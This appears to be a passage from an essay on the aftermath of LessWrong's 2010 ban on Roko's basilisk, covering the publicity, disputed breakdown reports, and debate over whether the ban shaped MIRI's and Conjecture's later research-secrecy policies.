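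Enforcing the ban made things worse. One user in the thread found that their comment had disappeared without notice, even though they had asked in it for a chance to edit it if it went too far. Another critic, waitingforgodel, threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time he saw a post censored, by emailing right-wing bloggers to try to get a harmful regulation passed. This was ordinary blackmail, with the threat stated openly. Yudkowsky did not give in, and the user's post about the episode fell to a score of −75.

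Yudkowsky conceded in the same debate that he had "botched" the censorship. He said he should have privately asked Roko to take the post down and made no public comment. Roko replied that he would have taken it down. The researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute also thought the deletion was a mistake, because it had led more people to read and think about the argument. The researcher still expected the argument to do most readers more harm than good, though new information might change that estimate. The researcher also offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, excluding spam and similar cases.

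### Publicity

LessWrong kept the ban until October 2015, but the subject had spread beyond the forum long before then. In the first weeks, one user claimed to have a backup of everything on LessWrong, including the deleted comments. After RationalWiki mentioned the affair in its article on LessWrong, distressed readers began emailing it for help with an idea they could not discuss on the forum. Its editors wrote a separate article partly to help them. They noted that the deleted comments contained many good refutations, so the ban had hidden reassuring arguments from the readers it was supposed to protect.

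For several years RationalWiki was the main public source on the argument. *Slate* covered it in July 2014 as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic xkcd mentioned it that November. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, users noted that RationalWiki's page was at or near the top of Google's results. One wrote that Yudkowsky could hardly complain after censoring the subject on his own site for years. Others thought his angry replies on Reddit were making things worse, and someone suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Yudkowsky confirmed in the thread that he had removed people from a LessWrong Facebook group for what he considered stupid comments, including mockery of the basilisk, and at least one of them had spent months wondering what he had done wrong.

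The ban also convinced many outsiders that LessWrong users accepted Roko's argument, since people do not usually suppress an idea they think is silly. Yudkowsky had said publicly in December 2010 that the post was wrong, but only deep in a comment thread, and the ban kept other users from explaining their views. The best available figures come from a 2016 survey that asked LessWrong readers and former readers if they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not apply to the whole readership, and a person can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it. Even so, the figures suggest that the idea worried some of the community but not most of it.

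### The breakdown claims

The most damaging story was that the post had caused nervous breakdowns. It came mainly from the post itself, where Roko wrote that one person at the institute had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares", and wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky quoted that sentence at the top of his reply, which may be why some writers later attributed the claim to him.

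The story began with one anonymous person who had nightmares, and it grew as it was retold. In 2012 the *Observer* reported a rumor that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Two years later *Slate* wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a later commentary on fears of superintelligence, repeats *Slate*'s sentence.

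The story also comes partly from Yudkowsky's own deletion notice, which mentioned psychological damage to "at least some readers". He did not say how many readers he meant or what had happened to them, and he did not mention breakdowns. But the notice refers to more than one person, so those who later dismissed the whole story as a distortion of Roko's sentence went too far.

About a decade later, the person with the nightmares answered through another LessWrong user. They said they had been anxious about acausal blackmail and related ideas, not the basilisk in particular, before and during a visiting fellowship at the institute in 2009–10. They did not consider any of it a nervous breakdown, and said an observer would not have noticed much out of the ordinary. Some of this anxiety came before Roko's post, so the post cannot have caused all of it.

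The evidence of milder harm is stronger. Roko described his own distress under his own username, and RationalWiki's editors heard from worried readers. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world, which is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario.

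The person's statement came out of a dispute over Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, which said that the site had banned the subject because Yudkowsky had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. A LessWrong user asked for evidence good enough to correct the article, and wanted an explicit denial from Yudkowsky. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, and that none of the three sources cited for the sentence supported it. Another participant found that one of them did contain the "point of breakdown" line, but neither Roko's post nor Yudkowsky's notice supports that claim.

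One participant eventually decided the article was accurate enough after reading a new post about MIRI, apparently the one by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. But an account of MIRI's later years could not show what had happened to LessWrong readers in 2010. Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk now says people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential.

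## Whether the ban set a precedent for secrecy at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 until June 2017, gave the most direct testimony connecting Roko's post with later secrecy at the institute. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she wrote that MIRI's leaders were considering mathematical models in which agents precommit to actions and extort one another, a more general version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. They regarded the details as an information hazard and did not want them shared. She described this as "in line with" Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko.

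That phrase compares the two decisions without attributing one to the other, and Taylor does not report anyone at MIRI citing the ban as a reason. The official reason was that releasing the mathematics would have bad consequences, most of which nobody specified. The leaders may have feared new forms of acausal blackmail or something else.

They did not treat the whole subject as secret. Armstrong's simple model of blackmail had been public since 2010, and Soares and Fallenstein discussed a blackmailer with a copy of an AI's source code in 2015. MIRI's *Technical Governance* page also lists a paper proving that agents with limited computing power can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they have strong guarantees about how each will respond to the other. If Taylor is right, MIRI published work on this kind of cooperation and on basic cases of blackmail, but withheld something more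 detailed about extortion.

Taylor also describes an effect outside the institute. An acquaintance made her promise secrecy before telling her how someone in their circle had died, because the story supposedly contained an information hazard involving precommitments and extortion. Taylor thought the demand followed what community leaders had asked of people in general, though she did not know whether they would have approved of it in this case. In her view, people who had never worked at MIRI had learned to keep quiet about a class of ideas.

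### Secrecy between colleagues

Two months earlier, Taylor had described wider restrictions in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organization close to MIRI.) Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to admit it existed. They were supposed to discuss their work instead with Nate Soares, the executive director, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor says people also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, saying that discussing it openly would make AI come sooner.

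Her explanation for these restrictions has little to do with Roko. She writes that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders came to believe, around the beginning of 2017, that human-level AI would arrive much sooner than they had expected. The extortion models are the only research she connects with the ban.

Soares replied that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". In the same discussion, Taylor recalled hearing at a meeting about a policy, apparently the one against asking questions, and acknowledged that not everyone remembered it. The exact rule is therefore uncertain, but MIRI did have secret projects, since it announced in 2018 that it would withhold the technical details of research it had begun the year before.

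### The 2018 policy

Nate Soares (2018) set out the new policy that November, in a post that several MIRI staff members helped write. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. The research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As part of the new work, MIRI looked for alternatives to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks by adjusting them in small steps.

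His summary gave five reasons:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity's future.
2. Outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Soares compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages on electromagnetism were much less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.
3. Researchers would reach the important insights faster if they did not have to explain themselves to a wide audience.
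4. The insights might help others build more capable AI, and researchers could think more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

The first three reasons are about speed and usefulness, and would apply even to harmless research. The other two concern the danger of faster progress in AI. None of the five depends on the idea that learning something could expose the learner to blackmail.

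Soares explained the danger with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should publish its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like that. His other comparison was probability theory, which a programmer can mostly ignore when building an image classifier, but which was central to the discovery of machine learning. A good theory of how to aim an AI at a goal might similarly lead others to more powerful systems. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of discovery a given insight would be. He also noted that the risk of leading others to more powerful systems matters less if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, since new theory would have little time to affect them.

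Dai had raised essentially the same concern in his argument with Nesov in 2011 and 2012, so the policy is much closer to that debate than to the ban. Soares mentions neither in his explanation. He says MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because the drawbacks were too great when the institute depended more on outreach and had less money. The timing can therefore be explained without Roko.

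The same post contains evidence of an older habit. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR, who recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Salamon added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she called an even more extreme example. Yudkowsky had mentioned only the time a full account of that theory would take, so her remark adds another possible motive for the delay. She gives no date for the check and does not say what the group feared. But the institute was already describing some topics as "non-dangerous" in 2009, which suggests that it was screening ideas before Roko posted anything. The ban and the 2018 policy may both have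 come from that habit, in which case the ban need not have led to the policy.

### Whether closed rooms help people think

Soares's most unusual argument is that secrecy can help researchers think. People at MIRI knew that an insight about safety might also help someone build a dangerous AI, perhaps five or ten years later. Checking an idea for that risk took effort, so they tended to shy away from ideas they had not yet checked. He thought these might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a long process, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

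The evidence for this is what researchers, including Soares, said about their own experience. Soares reports no comparison of how much the open and closed groups achieved. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong link to the announcement, found this argument the most surprising and asked whether others recognized the experience. The user Davidmanheim said he did. People in biosecurity also avoid discussing some of their work publicly because it might give bad actors ideas, and he thought that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

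MIRI acknowledged that its policy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get advice from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. Other researchers would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights, and keeping secrets would take effort. Soares called the loss of collaboration with outsiders working on the same questions "a real cost and not worth dismissing", but he still expected a significant net speed-up from the policy.

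The policy had exceptions. One researcher who joined later agreed with MIRI that his work would remain public by default, because he thought making AI safe required collaboration across the field. Someone replied to his announcement that a project should be made public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone on it thought it obviously should be. The policy was meant to spare researchers from having to decide about publication too early, not to overrule them.

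### What outsiders lose

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told *Axios* that the step was useful, if only because it would produce evidence about the consequences. Donald Hobson, a LessWrong reader, pointed out that the people who would make the important discoveries might still be students, who decide whether to enter a field by reading its existing work. He suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. Another reader, TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said he understood the decision but that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had.

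Duplication can be useful. John_Maxwell argued in the same thread that several independent teams are unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw, just as NASA has had three teams write the same software, with the output chosen by vote. But this only works if someone can compare the results, which requires every team to share its work.

Pace thought the policy made sense for a group concerned only with research progress, but called it a very bad strategy for building a field. According to a later essay, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, one result is that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, what failed, or why. Publishing failures could save other researchers years, and an approach that did not work is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous AI. MIRI's second reason, that half-formed ideas are not much use to outsiders, is weaker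 for failed approaches.

In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more generally against secrecy in technology. He said that when outside experts cannot examine a project, people inside it settle technical disputes by political strength, and mistakes that powerful people are attached to survive. In his view, secrecy may work well for a short time, while a group still has the habits it learned in the open, and then do increasing damage. A later critic answered that some secret organizations have worked for decades without obviously getting worse. The US National Security Agency, for example, probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, years before it appeared in public research. The critic accepted that secrecy worsens a group's judgment, but doubted that the damage must grow over time. On this view the harm is steady, and can be worth accepting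 if the secret is dangerous enough.

### What insiders cannot check

Taylor's central objection is that nobody could verify the need for secrecy. MIRI asked employees and donors to accept large claims about its importance, but withheld the information they needed to assess those claims on the grounds that it was dangerous. It also withheld what they needed to judge whether that information really was dangerous, so they could only trust the leaders.

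As an example, she says Soares told her in a conversation that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, were probably already available and somebody only had to put them together. She says he would not explain how, because that would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She took him to be implying that he knew of a workable design. Soares replied that he had not meant to say the pieces were likely to be available, and had not thought either of them would produce a workable design. If so, this was a misunderstanding, but secrecy made it hard to correct because she could not ask to see the evidence.

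A defender of secrecy could answer, as defenders of the 2010 ban did, that showing people the evidence spreads the hazard. This defense works only if those who do see the evidence have good judgment and some reason to be honest about it. MIRI could have asked a few trusted outsiders to examine a sample of the withheld work without publishing it.

Readers of Taylor's posts disagreed about the rule against asking colleagues about their projects. Some thought it absurd, because a small group trying to outpace the rest of the world needs to talk. Others answered that military and intelligence organizations normally tell even trusted employees only what they need to know, because everyone sometimes makes mistakes. One commenter suggested that some researchers might prefer a simple rule of silence to working out each time what they could say. Another argued for setting up rules early, because by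 the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late.

That last argument justifies having a policy before there is anything important to hide, but it doesn't justify every possible policy. A commenter, apparently Taylor herself, pointed out that the rule concealed only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would tell a spy almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one. This objection holds even if compartmentalizing information is generally sensible.

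Taylor also argues that calling something an information hazard can hide facts that people ought to know. In the case of the death, the supposed hazard later appeared on a public blog, and she came to think the label had served to cover up the circumstances. A critic replied that her broader charge of concealment was almost entirely unsubstantiated, and that the people hiding the facts in this one possible exception were not the community leaders she had criticized. The reply limits MIRI's responsibility but does not address her point about the label, which anyone can use to discourage questions.

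Secrecy can also be hard on the person keeping the secret. Taylor says colleagues encouraged her to think about the harm of publishing but not the harm of staying silent. She says being unable to discuss frightening ideas was worse for her than the ideas themselves, and she believes this contributed to a mental health crisis after she left. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed her account and mostly blamed a group of MIRI's critics she had been close to, an explanation she rejected. Her experience cannot show how secrecy affected other employees, but the comparison with classified work is not reassuring. One person who had done such work thought that employees could lose their security clearance for reporting a mental health problem, which would give them a reason to hide it.

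### Conjecture's narrower rules

The AI safety company Conjecture published a secrecy policy in 2022, after feedback from Yudkowsky and other researchers. The policy distinguishes information that could harm the person who learns it from information that could harm everyone if it spreads. It covers only information of the second kind that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and expressly excludes anything that is merely bad for the company's reputation. It would not have covered Roko's post, or mathematics about extortion unless that mathematics also helped someone build more capable AI.

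Conjecture defended compartments with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation is simplified because it treats leaks as independent, but it shows why an organization might restrict secrets even among people it trusts.

Every project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, a private one may be shared with named groups, and anyone may hear about a public one. A coordinator has access to everything and must give a good reason to refuse a request to make a new project secret. A private project can be released only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture suggested Yudkowsky as one of these outsiders.

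These rules meet several of Taylor's objections. Employees may say that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more about it, and should admit they are withholding something if asked directly. Outsiders take part in decisions to publish, and the whole staff reviews the policy every quarter. But the rules still favor secrecy, because starting a secret project is easy and any one member can block its release. The outside reviewers consider only work that someone has proposed to publish, so nobody independent examines what stays secret.

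### What became of MIRI's policy

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares had concluded by December 2020 that the private research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Secrecy may have slowed the work, or the problem may have been too hard. Taylor thought MIRI's private research after 2017 was worse than its earlier public research, but admitted that her disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the change. The speed-up Soares had expected in 2018 was not enough to produce a breakthrough, and outsiders have little of the evidence Clark had hoped for, because most of the work remains private.

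Some people working with Soares continued to withhold ideas for several more years. A member of a team whose project ended in 2023 said they had worried that if they discussed their work with other safety researchers, their mindset might spread to OpenAI and speed up AI development there. Looking back, he put the chance that the mindset was useful at 15%, and the chance that it would then spread at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with caution and 7.5% without it. He thought the team had believed in the danger on too little evidence and should have shared more. Soares said he had never been confident that his ideas would speed up AI, only that some of them might, and that he had left decisions about sharing to the team's leader.

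In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research, and it now describes candid communication as a good default. In its June 2024 newsletter, it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers, whose field included decision theory. Alignment research is now a fairly small part of MIRI's activities, so its policy of withholding results has much less to cover. Its recent updates include policy memos and public warnings about superintelligent AI. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain AI research.

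Someone discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser complained that the institute had hidden most of its work for fear of information hazards and was now asking the public for money. A MIRI employee replied that it had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" for fear of speeding up superintelligence, but that people overestimated how much of its secrecy this explained. The employee said MIRI did not publish full lists of its projects mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee did not mention acausal threats or say whether the policy was still in force.

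The clearest later statement on acausal ideas themselves is *Acausal normalcy*, an essay by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about whether acausal trade is feasible. To reassure readers, Critch argues that no powerful information hazards about such trade survive clear and careful reasoning. His argument does not rule out harm to people who reason badly or are already frightened, the readers Yudkowsky said he was protecting in 2010. One commenter asked whether Critch had discussed the claim with other researchers before publishing it, and whether they agreed.
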